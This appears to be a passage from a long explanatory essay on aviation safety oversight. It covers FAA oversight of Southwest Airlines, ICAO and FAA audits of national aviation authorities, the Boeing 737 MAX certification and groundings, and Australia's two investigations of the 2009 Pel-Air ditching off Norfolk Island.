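Gawadzinski also outlasted his superiors. Mills said the office had gone through five managers in the five years before he arrived in November 2004. A new manager would have had to learn about the airline from a subordinate who already knew it well. In 2003, Gawadzinski was powerful enough to block one of the future whistleblowers from reviewing how Southwest handled directives across its fleet.

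FAA headquarters might have noticed that such a review was overdue, but it did not. Scovel overstated the problem when he told Congress that 21 key inspections at Southwest were at least five years overdue. The inspections were due every five years, and his table counts the months since the FAA last carried out each one, or since October 2000 if it had no record of one. One inspection was only 12 days late, but the most relevant one, of the airline's system for following directives, was about two and a half years late. In 2005, the inspector general had found that FAA inspectors at five other large airlines failed to complete 26% of their planned inspections, so the agency as a whole seems to have gradually let inspections lapse.

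Gawadzinski's conduct is closer to capture, and AeroSafety World (2008) used that term for the relationship at issue in the hearing. Southwest clearly benefited, and Mills said the airline complained about Boutris because he found more faults than other inspectors. But Gawadzinski said he was protecting the FAA, and Mills thought Gawadzinski hoped for promotion at headquarters, which favoured cooperation with airlines. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, there is strong evidence that enforcement moved in the airline's favour, but weaker evidence that the airline's own efforts caused this.

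### Two recommendations the FAA refused

Scovel made seven recommendations. The FAA generally agreed with these five:

- Inspectors should verify that an airline has corrected the cause of a violation, and check this again before accepting a repeat disclosure.
- A second official should review each disclosure before the FAA accepts and closes it.
- Former inspectors should wait for a "cooling-off" period before working with the FAA on behalf of an airline they inspected.
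- The FAA should track inspections and alert local, regional and national offices when they are overdue.
- A national team should periodically review how the FAA oversees airlines.

The FAA rejected the other two recommendations, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership Programs* (2008). These were to rotate supervisory inspectors periodically and to create an independent organisation to investigate safety concerns raised by FAA employees. The inspector general considered both fundamental and urged the FAA to reconsider. FlightGlobal reported on a bill that would have moved principal inspectors to a different airline every five years.

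Rotation would have separated Gawadzinski from Southwest before their relationship grew so close. But the FAA would have lost some of his knowledge of the airline, and a newcomer might have applied quite different standards. A team appointed by the transportation secretary after the hearing found a "remarkable degree of variation in regulatory ideologies" among FAA field staff, as quoted in NATA's *Independent Report Released On FAA's Approach To Safety* (2008). The region was already moving managers around, which had strengthened Gawadzinski's position. Mills wanted the FAA to rotate the regional managers too, because they had known about the problem and left it alone.

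Scovel, the inspector general, used an earlier case to argue for an independent complaints body. In 2005, an inspector at Northwest Airlines warned that replacements for striking mechanics lacked training. The airline complained about him, and his managers gave him office duties. The FAA's first review team looked at training files but not at 121 problems that inspectors had already found with the replacements' work. A second, more independent team confirmed some of his concerns, yet the FAA told him his concerns had no merit. In 2008, the FAA was planning a new review unit under Flight Standards, the branch that employs the inspectors. Scovel wanted the unit to be outside the FAA's aviation safety organisation altogether.

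### The Office of Audit and Evaluation

The FAA's Office of Audit and Evaluation now largely fits that description. It investigates safety complaints from whistleblowers and runs the agency's hotlines. FAA's *Office of Audit and Evaluation* describes the office as an independent staff office that reports directly to the administrator, the head of the FAA. A complaint about an inspection office can therefore bypass regional managers and Flight Standards. Under a 2012 law, the office's director notifies the administrator of any probable safety violation that needs immediate correction. The director can recommend grounding aircraft, but other officials decide whether to.

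The office also acts as the FAA's liaison with the inspector general, GAO and the Office of Special Counsel when they examine the agency, a role that fits awkwardly with its first.

### The second round at Southwest

A hotline complaint in early 2018 and an engine failure that April prompted the Department of Transportation's inspector general to look at Southwest again. The engine failure caused the first death of a passenger on a US airline in more than nine years. The resulting audit, *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines' Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020), covers two main problems.

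The first concerned the weight of luggage and cargo, which affects how a plane handles. Southwest's ground staff counted bags by hand, and pilots often received wrong figures. From March 2018 to July 2019, the airline recorded more than 4,000 errors of at least 300 pounds, the largest nearly 7,000 pounds. The FAA had agreed that Southwest would investigate every error over 300 pounds, but its inspectors did not check that the airline was doing so. They accepted voluntary disclosures of larger errors even though the violations were continuing and the FAA had opened its own investigation before the first disclosure. Southwest argued that errors below 1,500 pounds did not affect safety. FAA officials did not accept that such figures were accurate, but still used 1,500 pounds as the threshold for reporting.

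The second problem was 88 used planes that Southwest had bought, mostly from foreign airlines. The FAA relies on private representatives to approve such aircraft, a form of delegation it also uses with Boeing. The process normally takes three to four weeks, but the representatives approved 71 of the planes on the same day as their repair-station inspection, based on the airline's summaries of maintenance records. Southwest later found 360 major repairs it had not known about. By October 4, 2019, it had thoroughly inspected 39 planes and found undocumented, nonconforming or unverifiable repairs on 24 of them. If the other 49 were similar, about 30 would have had such repairs too.

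On October 24, the inspector general's staff briefed the FAA on these findings. The same day, the director of the Office of Audit and Evaluation sent the administrator an urgent memo, *Southwest Airlines Airworthiness Concerns* (Foushee, 2019). He called it "nonsensical" to claim that the planes held valid certificates, because the FAA had issued the certificates before Southwest had translated all the maintenance records into English. He recommended suspending or revoking the certificates of the 49 uninspected planes. FAA officials instead asked Southwest for more risk assessments, and the planes kept flying.

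The office had done what its designers could have hoped for by listening to a whistleblower, judging the danger independently and reporting its view to the head of the agency, who was free to disregard the advice. Three months later, because of his office's liaison role, Foushee signed the FAA's formal reply to the inspector general, although he had opposed the agency's decision. In the reply, the FAA conceded that the local office had broken agency guidance and set out what it had done since.

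Southwest rejected any suggestion that it would tolerate lower standards, in a statement quoted in Fronteras Desk's *FAA Inspector General Issues Report Critical Of FAA, Southwest Airlines*.

### What the FAA had fixed and what recurred

Four whistleblowers also complained about the FAA's Southwest office to the Office of Special Counsel, which referred their complaints to the Department of Transportation in April 2020. The department first assigned the case to its inspector general, then moved it to the Office of Audit and Evaluation in February 2022. That office's report came out in April 2022, two years after the referral (Department of Transportation, 2022). The office upheld five of the eight allegations in full and one in part, relying mostly on earlier investigations.

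Some things had improved by then. Southwest's rate of weight errors had stayed below 0.5% since September 2020, and the inspector general had verified the data. The airline had paid $200,000 of a proposed $3.92 million penalty, and the rest was deferred. The FAA had withdrawn Southwest's authority to inspect its own newly acquired planes, and had completed three of the four recommended changes to its oversight of the representatives who approve those planes.

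But misuse of voluntary disclosure had returned, and it extended to a separate programme for reports by individual employees. A committee of airline, pilots' union and FAA representatives decides which of those reports to accept. In February 2019, a Southwest plane damaged both wings while trying to land in Connecticut, and the committee accepted the pilots' report before investigators had finished their work. A former committee member said two or three FAA representatives typically faced nine or ten people from the airline. According to several witnesses, the company and union members sometimes delayed a difficult case until a more lenient FAA representative was available. As early as 2009, the inspector general had criticised the programme for accepting unsuitable reports. The FAA introduced new training and an audit tool in 2021.

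The close relationships had also returned, this time at a higher level. In 2020, the acting principal maintenance inspector was married to a manager at a repair company that did heavy maintenance for Southwest. The FAA director responsible for airline oversight had once worked at the agency with Southwest's director of maintenance, and had helped restructure the Southwest office after the 2008 hearing. According to the report, these ties created at least the appearance of a conflict of interest.

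Gawadzinski hid his decision from his manager in 2007, but senior FAA managers knew about both the weight errors and the used planes in 2018 and 2019, so requiring a second signature would probably have changed little then. Rotating inspectors might not have helped either, because turnover can make inspectors less independent if an airline can affect who leaves. The office's management team changed 16 times in less than three years, and whistleblowers believed this was largely because Southwest was trying to influence the office's decisions.

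The office recommended that people who had never worked for the FAA assess the culture of its Southwest office. The Office of Special Counsel (2022) closed the case that July, after the FAA chose a firm for the assessment. One whistleblower objected that some staff were still giving in to the airline.

### Who checks the new office

In December 2020, a Senate committee reported that the FAA's Office of Audit and Evaluation did not necessarily conduct independent or impartial investigations. The FAA administrator asked the Department of Transportation's inspector general to examine the office. The inspector general found that the office's investigative practices met professional standards but that it lacked comprehensive written procedures. When the office sent hotline complaints to other parts of the FAA to investigate, it kept no records of why it considered their answers adequate. Its director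 also had broader duties than a 2020 law allowed. The FAA accepted all four recommendations, but the inspector general's published record still lists two as open, including the one to limit the director's duties.

The two bodies have also checked each other's work on Southwest. In 2020, the DOT's general counsel asked the inspector general to re-examine the office's report on how the FAA had approved the airline's long-distance flights. The inspector general did not substantiate the whistleblower's allegations. Other whistleblowers claimed that Southwest had persuaded the inspector general to remove or soften findings in the 2020 audit, but the department did not substantiate this claim either.

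No broader assessment of the office from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. In one successful recent case, the FAA increased its medical officers from 52 to 78 after the office investigated a complaint about delays in issuing medical certificates, according to Ryan, in *Whistleblower Prompts FAA Medical Review Changes*. However, a request to hire doctors is easier to meet than a request to ground 49 planes. In December 2025, the inspector general finished an audit of the FAA's oversight of United Airlines. The Associated Press reports that the audit also recommended an independent survey of inspectors' workloads and office culture.

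## Aviation authorities that check one another, and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airliners cross borders, so each country's aviation regulator, usually called its aviation authority, has to rely on regulators elsewhere. When an Ethiopian airliner lands in Frankfurt, German inspectors may check it, but they do not retest its pilots or audit the workshops that maintain it. Under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, countries recognise one another's certificates and licences if the rules for issuing them meet common minimum standards.

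Countries also rely on one another to check aircraft designs. The authority in the manufacturer's country examines a new model and issues a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets the safety rules. Authorities elsewhere usually accept the certificate after a shorter review, because few of them have the engineers to do more. Even the FAA has only roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has 40,000 or more engineers, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the aviation blog View from the Wing. The FAA therefore delegates much of the checking to Boeing employees. Because Indonesia's authority relied on the FAA, a passenger boarding a Boeing 737 MAX in Jakarta in 2018 was relying partly on checks by Boeing's own employees.

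### How ICAO scores a country

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has audited its member states' aviation authorities since 1999. Its auditors look for eight critical elements of safety oversight. The averages below come from ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* and cover 159 of the 193 members.

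| Critical element | What a state should have | Average score, 2014 | Average score, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Regulations | Detailed rules in line with ICAO's standards | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| 3. State system | An authority with enough staff and money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 4. Qualified personnel | Trained technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
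| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and safety information | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing and approval | Checks before anyone may operate | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspection of those with approvals | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Timely correction of known problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

Auditors test these elements with protocol questions, of which there were 790 in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024. An answer is unsatisfactory if the state cannot produce enough evidence. The state's score, called effective implementation, is

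satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100.

Suppose auditors ask the ski country, which has one small airline and builds no aircraft, only ten questions. Two of them are about approving aircraft designs and do not apply. The country satisfies the auditors on six of the other eight, so it scores 6/8, or 75%. If an aircraft factory then opens and the authority has nobody to approve its designs, the score falls to 6/10, or 60%, although the authority oversees the airline exactly as before.

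Each applicable question has the same weight in the overall score, so a missing procedure for amending regulations can lower the score as much as a failure to inspect an airline. An ICAO expert group found that some questions had nothing to do with safety oversight. ICAO has since added a separate score for priority questions, those with a significant effect on operational safety.

Countries do best at passing laws and worst at correcting known problems. The surveillance element is the most relevant to Boeing because it covers how an authority supervises the people it appoints to carry out oversight for it. But the audit assesses the authority's system and is not designed to find a fault in a particular aircraft.

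ICAO carried out roughly 40 full audits in three years. At that pace, it would need more than 14 years to audit every member. When it compared states' latest audits with their previous ones, 50 scores had risen, by an average of 20.8 points, and 39 had fallen, by an average of 15.3. ICAO takes the net gain as a sign that its audits improve oversight. The audits may have helped, but ICAO has no comparison group of unaudited countries, and changes this large may also reflect revised questions or differences between auditors.

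### The American rating

According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the United States runs its own checks on the aviation authorities of countries whose airlines fly to the United States or sell seats jointly with an American airline. The FAA rates the authority, not the airline, and assigns Category 1 if the authority meets ICAO's standards and Category 2 if it does not.

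The FAA put Costa Rica in Category 2 in 2019, after 23 years in Category 1. Flight Safety Foundation reported that the FAA had reassessed the country's aviation authority in October 2018 and discussed the results with it the following February. Costa Rican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any. This penalized the airlines for their government's failings, which gave them a reason to press for reform. Passengers on the existing flights, however, still relied on oversight the FAA had judged inadequate. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) shows Costa Rica back in Category 1 by April 2025, with Bangladesh and six Eastern Caribbean states in Category 2.

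The American rating has consequences, whereas ICAO can do little more than publish its findings, but the rating is a less independent second opinion than it appears. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013) describes a checklist built on the same eight critical elements that ICAO uses, and allows the agency to replace its own visit with reliable information from other sources. This avoids duplicate audits, but if the FAA relies on ICAO's findings, any mistakes in them can carry over into its rating.

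### Do countries with higher scores have fewer accidents?

Flight Safety Foundation quotes ICAO as stating that effective implementation "was shown to correlate with accident rates". An early ICAO analysis used only the first 53 audits of a new series.

Outside researchers found a similar pattern. Spence's master's thesis, *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (2013), found that countries that complied more fully with ICAO's standards had lower fatality rates, whatever their wealth or the size of their airline industry. *International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) used a negative binomial regression, which suits counts of rare events that come in clusters. It again found that compliance was related to fatality rates, as were a country's GDP and population.

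These results do not establish that better oversight prevented accidents. Countries that satisfy auditors may also have better radar, longer runways and airlines with newer planes, and controlling for GDP removes only part of that difference. Accidents are also so rare that their rate varies widely from year to year. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, cites figures from the airlines' trade association showing that Africa's accident rate fell by about a third, from 12.13 per million flights in 2024 to 7.86 in 2025. Better oversight is unlikely to explain such a large drop in one year.

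Counting accidents by the airline's country has another limit, which matters more for the 737 MAX. Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines were flying the two planes that crashed, so a study using this method would count one crash against each of those countries and none against the United States, where the plane was designed.

### What Boeing's own staff approved

The FAA approved the first 737 MAX in March 2017. The Democratic staff of the House transportation committee noted in *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) that the FAA did so by amending an existing type certificate, because the MAX was the twelfth model derived from the original 737. When a certificate is amended, reviewers focus on what has changed, which saves work if the manufacturer describes the changes fully.

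One change was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so if that sensor was wrong, the software could push the nose down again each time the pilots corrected it. Boeing had made the system more powerful during development, and most pilots did not know it existed.

Boeing did much of the certification work itself under Organization Designation Authorization, a programme in which the FAA authorises a unit within a company to perform tasks on its behalf. The unit's members judge whether their employer's designs and aircraft comply with the rules. The argument for this arrangement is that these employees know the aircraft better than any outsider could. But they depend on Boeing for their pay and promotion, so they are not independent of the industry.

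### Fifteen predicted crashes

A 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed after take-off from Jakarta on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on what to do if the plane kept pushing its nose down. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

In early December, FAA staff estimated that without a software fix, the worldwide fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, even if 99 out of 100 crews responded correctly. The House committee made the estimate public at a hearing a year later.

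The number sounds damning, but the FAA never meant to leave the software unchanged for decades. For illustration, suppose that the fleet would eventually have 4,800 planes, each flying for 45 years, with the risk spread evenly. The estimate then implies

15 ÷ (4,800 × 45) ≈ 0.00007 crashes per plane per year.

Around 350 planes were flying at the time, and they accumulated about 125 plane-years in the 4.3 months between the two crashes, so the expected number of crashes was about 0.009. On these assumptions, the FAA could reasonably think a second crash before the repair was unlikely, with a chance of about 1 in 100.

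The calculation's accuracy depended on its assumption about pilots. At Davis-Besse, NRC staff had likewise made a careful risk estimate for a short period but missed the main source of danger. When a second MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, either a 1-in-100 event had occurred or the estimate for the MAX was far too low. The crash should have immediately made the second explanation much more plausible.

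### Four days in March

The second plane belonged to Ethiopian Airlines and crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day, March 11, and Indonesia followed within hours. The FAA then told other authorities that the aircraft was still airworthy. On March 12, Singapore, Australia, Britain, the European Union and others stopped it from flying. Canada did so on March 13, and the United States followed that afternoon, citing evidence from the crash site and satellite data that showed a flight path like that of the Lion Air flight.

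The authorities that grounded the 737 MAX first needed less evidence to act than the FAA did, though their information was no better. Everyone knew that two nearly new planes of the same model had crashed in similar circumstances within five months. The FAA wanted data linking the accidents, a position similar to the NRC's demand for proof, which GAO criticised. But a plane, unlike a reactor, can return to service the next morning if the alarm turns out to be false.

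The groundings were not all independent judgements, because once the largest authorities had acted, a minister elsewhere would have needed courage to keep the plane flying. The FAA eventually faced the same pressure, though it is impossible to tell how much this contributed to its decision to ground the plane, compared with the new data.

### What three investigations found

On June 1, 2019, the FAA chartered the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel to examine how the FAA had approved the MAX's flight controls. Its members came from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Europe, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (Bellamy, 2019). Unlike the IAEA teams that review nuclear regulators, the panel could examine a single approval that was already known to have gone wrong.

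That October, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess Boeing's proposals properly. It also found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Insurance Journal (2019) adds that the panel thought the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design. The criticism carries some weight because the FAA had commissioned the review and had people on the panel. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the findings a blow to the FAA's long-standing position as the leading aviation authority.

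In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in that process had led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. FAA engineers did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the system until after the Lion Air crash. An ICAO auditor could therefore have asked whether the FAA had a documented procedure for approving designs and used it, and recorded a satisfactory answer.

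The House committee's inquiry was the harshest. Its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Drawing on whistleblowers' accounts, the committee's staff found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, its customers and pilots. The majority's staff wrote the report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported that Republicans on the committee called it "partisan". But its central finding about the FAA agrees with those of the foreign authorities and the inspector general, who had no stake in that dispute.

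The findings are stronger evidence that the FAA depended on Boeing for information than that Boeing had captured it. The FAA had arranged its work so that Boeing employees could see the whole design and its own engineers could not. If Boeing left something out, nobody at the agency was well placed to notice, however loyal to the public they were. Foreign authorities that had accepted the FAA's approval in 2017 were even worse placed, because their information had been filtered first by Boeing and then by the FAA.

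### A new law and a separate European review

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS and gives the FAA a say in who may join a company's delegated unit. It bars managers from interfering with the unit's members, protects members' direct contact with the FAA, and extends whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees. It also limits the FAA's ability to delegate critical design features until the agency has reviewed the assumptions behind them, including assumptions about how pilots will react.

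The law left the unit's members on Boeing's payroll. It also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation by reorganising the unit, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. A ban on interference is hard to enforce if employees cannot be sure why they missed a raise.

Europe changed its practice without waiting for American legislation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) announced in 2019 that it would approve the changes to the MAX itself and examine more of the flight controls than the part Boeing was repairing. Its own pilots tested the plane in flight in September 2020. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again on November 18, 2020, and EASA did so on January 27, 2021.

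The European review produced some differences. EASA allowed pilots to disconnect a distracting stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, and it temporarily barred the MAX from certain high-precision landings. It also got Boeing to commit to developing another source of data on the angle of the nose, as a check on the plane's two sensors. This was an important gain because a single faulty sensor had set off each accident.

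### Grounding, auditing and the price of a second look

In March 2019, the power of countries outside the United States to ground the 737 MAX did more to protect passengers than ICAO's audits did. These countries could act without the FAA's agreement, and the groundings took effect within hours. ICAO's audits score whether an authority has the staff, rules and procedures it needs, and a country can respond to a poor score over several years.

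But grounding is a crude measure that comes late. No country grounded the MAX after the Lion Air crash, when doing so would have saved the 157 people on the Ethiopian plane. Each authority had the legal power to ground it, but none had examined MCAS closely enough to know that it should. By the time the planes were grounded, the accidents had already exposed the flaw, and grounding could only limit the damage. Audits could also have benefits that a comparison with one emergency will miss, such as persuading a government to hire inspectors who then prevent an accident.

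An independent technical review combines some advantages of both, because it gives an authority its own reasons to act before an accident. It is also expensive, because every authority that repeats the work needs scarce specialists and the manufacturer has to answer similar questions many times. Airlines may also have to fly the same aircraft under different rules. For European airlines, the immediate effect of the review was to keep planes idle for up to ten more weeks, though part of that time went into work the airlines would have wanted done anyway.

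Separate reviews can also serve purposes other than safety. China lifted its ban on the MAX only in December 2021, and its airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. Chinese regulators had been right to ground the aircraft first, but trade relations with the United States were poor and a Chinese company was developing a competitor. Outsiders cannot easily tell caution from protectionism when an authority does not publish its reasons. Authorities could reduce both the cost of separate reviews and the doubt about their motives by dividing the work. Each would examine a few new or critical features using the manufacturer's original data and publish its findings. A dozen reviews of the manufacturer's summary would cost more and might all miss the same omission.

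### What Boeing may approve in 2026

After the crashes, the FAA took back a different task it had delegated to Boeing, issuing airworthiness certificates. These confirm that a finished plane matches the approved design and is safe to operate. The FAA did this for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022, because of defects in production.

According to View from the Wing, FAA officials tried to return the task in August 2023, but the inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for doing so and had relied on only three inspections for the 787. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The FAA capped production and later sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations (Fortune, 2025).

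From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) announced in July that quality findings over eight months had been comparable whether it or Boeing issued the certificates. Since July 20, 2026, Boeing has again been allowed to issue them for every 737 MAX and 787. The agency promised to continue its inspections and argued that its staff could now look for problems earlier in production. In May 2025, it had already renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years.

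The alternating weeks were a much better test than three inspections, but the FAA's announcement gives no figures for them. Each plane also had only one certifier, so the FAA and Boeing's unit could have reported similar numbers of findings while missing the same kinds of defects. Factory staff could have known whose week it was. Published rechecks by FAA inspectors of planes that Boeing's unit had just passed would be more informative.

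Even a perfect final inspection would not have stopped MCAS, because the software was part of the approved design. Type certification matters most for faults of that kind, and the FAA has become slower to grant it. The largest version, the MAX 10, first flew in June 2021, and the FAA cleared it in October 2026. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) says the approval followed extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights.

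## Who reviews the accident investigation boards

The public often learns of a regulator's failure from an accident investigation board. But the board's investigators can also overlook things, and outsiders struggle to check their work because the board holds the wreckage, recordings and interviews. The most thorough test of a board took place in Australia, where two teams from the same board investigated the same accident five years apart.

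### A ditching off Norfolk Island

On the night of November 18, 2009, a small jet operated by Pel-Air was flying a patient from Samoa to Australia. It was due to refuel on Norfolk Island, a remote Australian territory in the Pacific, but low cloud hid the runway and the plane did not have enough fuel to reach another airport. After four failed approaches, the pilots ditched in the sea. All six people on board escaped, two with serious injuries. A boat reached them 85 minutes later, after a firefighter happened to see the captain's torch.

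The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the country's accident board, published its findings in August 2012. *Ditching* (2012) lists three contributing factors, all concerning the crew. The captain had not planned the flight as the rules required, the crew did not get the latest forecast when they needed it, and they realised too late that the weather was worsening. The board also found that official guidance on fuel and weather updates was too general. It thought Pel-Air's procedures complied with the rules but did too little about the risks of flying to remote islands. It rated both problems as minor.

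The regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), classed air ambulance flights as "aerial work", so the plane, unlike a passenger charter flight, did not have to carry enough fuel to divert to another airport. The ATSB described this rule but did not analyse how well CASA had supervised Pel-Air.

### The documents the board had not used

Shortly after the ATSB published its report, a television programme questioned the findings. The Australian Senate asked one of its committees to investigate, and the committee made 26 recommendations in its May 2013 report, according to Australian Aviation's *Senate committee hands down poor verdict on performance of safety regulator* (2013).

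Much of the inquiry concerned two CASA documents. The first was CASA's special audit of Pel-Air in the weeks after the accident. The second, known as the Chambers Report, was an internal audit from August 2010 that criticised CASA's oversight of the company. The ATSB received the special audit only in July 2012. According to a note in the committee's report, published by the Parliament of Australia, the ATSB requested it after the captain's lawyer asked why it was not part of the investigation. The ATSB did not know about the Chambers Report during its investigation.

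The committee found that CASA had breached an agreement between the two agencies, and might have broken the law, by failing to hand over both documents, according to an extract reposted in *Truss*, a thread on a pilots' forum. It also blamed the ATSB, which it said had "repeatedly deflected suggestions" that failings at Pel-Air and CASA had contributed to the accident, as quoted in AINonline's *Australian Senate Report Criticizes Aviation Agencies* (2013). AVweb reported that the committee stopped short of accusing the agencies of collusion, but concluded that they had narrowed the investigation and left out larger safety problems.

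### What the Canadian reviewers found

The ATSB then asked its Canadian counterpart, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, for a peer review, published as *Independent review of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation methodologies and processes* (2014). The Canadian reviewers interviewed the ATSB's investigators, managers and commissioners, read the electronic case files, and compared the staff's work with the procedures in the ATSB's manuals. They did not reinvestigate the accident.

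They traced much of the trouble to a misunderstanding. CASA was running its own investigation of the ditching, and after a briefing in December 2009 the ATSB's lead investigator believed he had been told not to examine the same issues. His managers thought everyone knew that the board was fully independent. Nobody cleared this up for two and a half years. At Pel-Air, the board therefore interviewed only the two pilots and one manager. The lead investigator also chose not to request the special audit because he feared it would bias him.

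The ATSB had become a separate agency, outside the transport department, only four months before the accident. It was legally free to examine CASA, but its lead investigator did not do so. This explanation does not require regulatory capture, since he could have held back without anyone at CASA asking him to.

Three peer reviews of the board's draft raised concerns about its facts, analysis and conclusions. In the third, two investigators who were also pilots wrote six pages of comments and urged the author to say more about the organisational problems that CASA's own investigation had identified. A colleague assigned to help with the analysis had already asked to leave the case, saying there was too little evidence. The commissioners who head the ATSB first reviewed the draft 31 months after the accident. They asked why it made so little use of the special audit, but their comments changed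 nothing. The board had no procedure for checking that an author had dealt with reviewers' comments.

A simple calculation shows why more reviewers would not have helped much. Suppose each reviewer has a 70% chance of spotting a serious gap, independently of the others, and that the author fixes half of the gaps that anyone spots. With three reviewers, the chance that the gap gets fixed is

(1 − 0.3³) × 0.5 ≈ 49%.

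A fourth reviewer would raise this to 49.6%. Requiring someone to verify the author's response could raise it to as much as 97%, and the Canadians recommended such a rule as one of 14 proposals.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada also offered an innocent explanation for a change that had aroused suspicion. In February 2010, the ATSB had told CASA that the lack of guidance for pilots on weather updates was a "critical" safety issue, but the published report called it "minor". The Canadian board said the rating depended on which outcome an investigator considered the worst credible one. The risk was high if that outcome was the loss of an aircraft, and much lower if it was a diversion to another airport. The board considered the original label excessive and the evidence for it weak.

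The Canadian reviewers concluded that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) had sound methods but that its staff had applied them badly in the Norfolk Island investigation. The finding about the methods is less secure than the finding about the staff. To see how the methods worked elsewhere, the reviewers examined two other ATSB investigations, and both compared well with the Norfolk Island one. But the ATSB had proposed those two itself, and a random sample would have been better evidence of its usual standard.

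### What changed between the two reports

World of Aviation reported that Warren Truss, the minister responsible for transport, told parliament the board had made errors and asked the board to consider reopening the case. The ATSB reopened it on December 4, 2014. It appointed investigators and managers who had not worked on the first report. Greg Hood, who became chief commissioner before the work was finished, took no part because he had held a senior post at CASA at the time of the accident.

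The new team recovered the flight recorders, which the board had left on the seabed in 2010 because raising them would have cost more than A$200,000. According to the ATSB's *Media statement* (2017), the team also held more than 30 further interviews, including with CASA inspectors and other Pel-Air pilots. The second report, the ATSB's *Fuel planning event, weather-related event and ditching* (2017), came out eight years after the accident. It identified 36 safety factors, including 16 problems in an organisation or system. The 2012 report had identified seven safety factors, including two such problems.

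| Subject | 2012 report | 2017 report |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | Poor planning and late awareness of the weather | The same, plus a wrong method for calculating the point of no return and little discussion of options near the end |
| Fuel | Too little to allow for an engine failure or loss of cabin pressure | The same, and about 1,500 pounds less than Pel-Air's jets usually carried on such flights |
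| Pel-Air | Procedures met the rules but did not minimise risk | No explicit fuel rules or formal training for remote islands, and no second check of the captain's calculations |
| Fatigue | Too little evidence to judge | Captain probably tired enough to affect his performance, but no proof that this contributed |
| Air traffic services | No safety factor listed | Controllers in Fiji and New Zealand did not pass on all the weather information they should have |
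| CASA's rules | Guidance too general | Also no explicit fuel rules for this kind of flight, and lower standards for air ambulances |
| CASA's oversight | Not analysed | Weaknesses in how it planned surveillance and how it scoped and conducted audits |

SKYbrary's *WW24, vicinity Norfolk Island South Pacific, 2009*, an entry in an aviation safety reference work, notes that the second report confirmed flawed decisions by the crew as the direct cause. The first report, from 2012, was mostly right about the crew but badly incomplete about everyone else. Its lesson was that pilots should plan more carefully. The second, from 2017, also showed that neither Pel-Air nor CASA had a reliable way of noticing when pilots failed to do so.

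The new findings came too late to have their full effect. Pel-Air had improved its procedures during CASA's special audit, and since 2014 CASA had required all flights carrying passengers to remote islands, including air ambulances, to take enough fuel to divert. But CASA had not finished reclassifying air ambulance flights, and the ATSB recommended that it continue that work.

Senator Nick Xenophon wanted an inspector-general of aviation to oversee both the ATSB and CASA, according to *Aviation safety failure* (2014). Such an office could have demanded the missing documents earlier. But the ATSB's own reviewers had already pointed out the main gaps, so another monitor would have helped only if it could make the board respond. The board itself decided to reopen the case after a television programme exposed the failure and the Senate and a minister put pressure on it. The ATSB seldom reopens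 investigations. A list it released under freedom-of-information law (ATSB, 2025) shows one other case, a crash in South Australia in 2000.

### Who investigated the crash at Santiago de Compostela

On July 24, 2013, a fast train derailed near Santiago de Compostela in Spain, killing about 80 people. Spain's rail accident board, CIAF, reported on the crash in 2014. In 2015, a study for a judicial investigation found that a major factor was the lack of a working onboard system to brake a speeding train. The victims' association complained to the European Commission, which asked the EU's railway agency to examine CIAF's investigation, according to Railway Technology.

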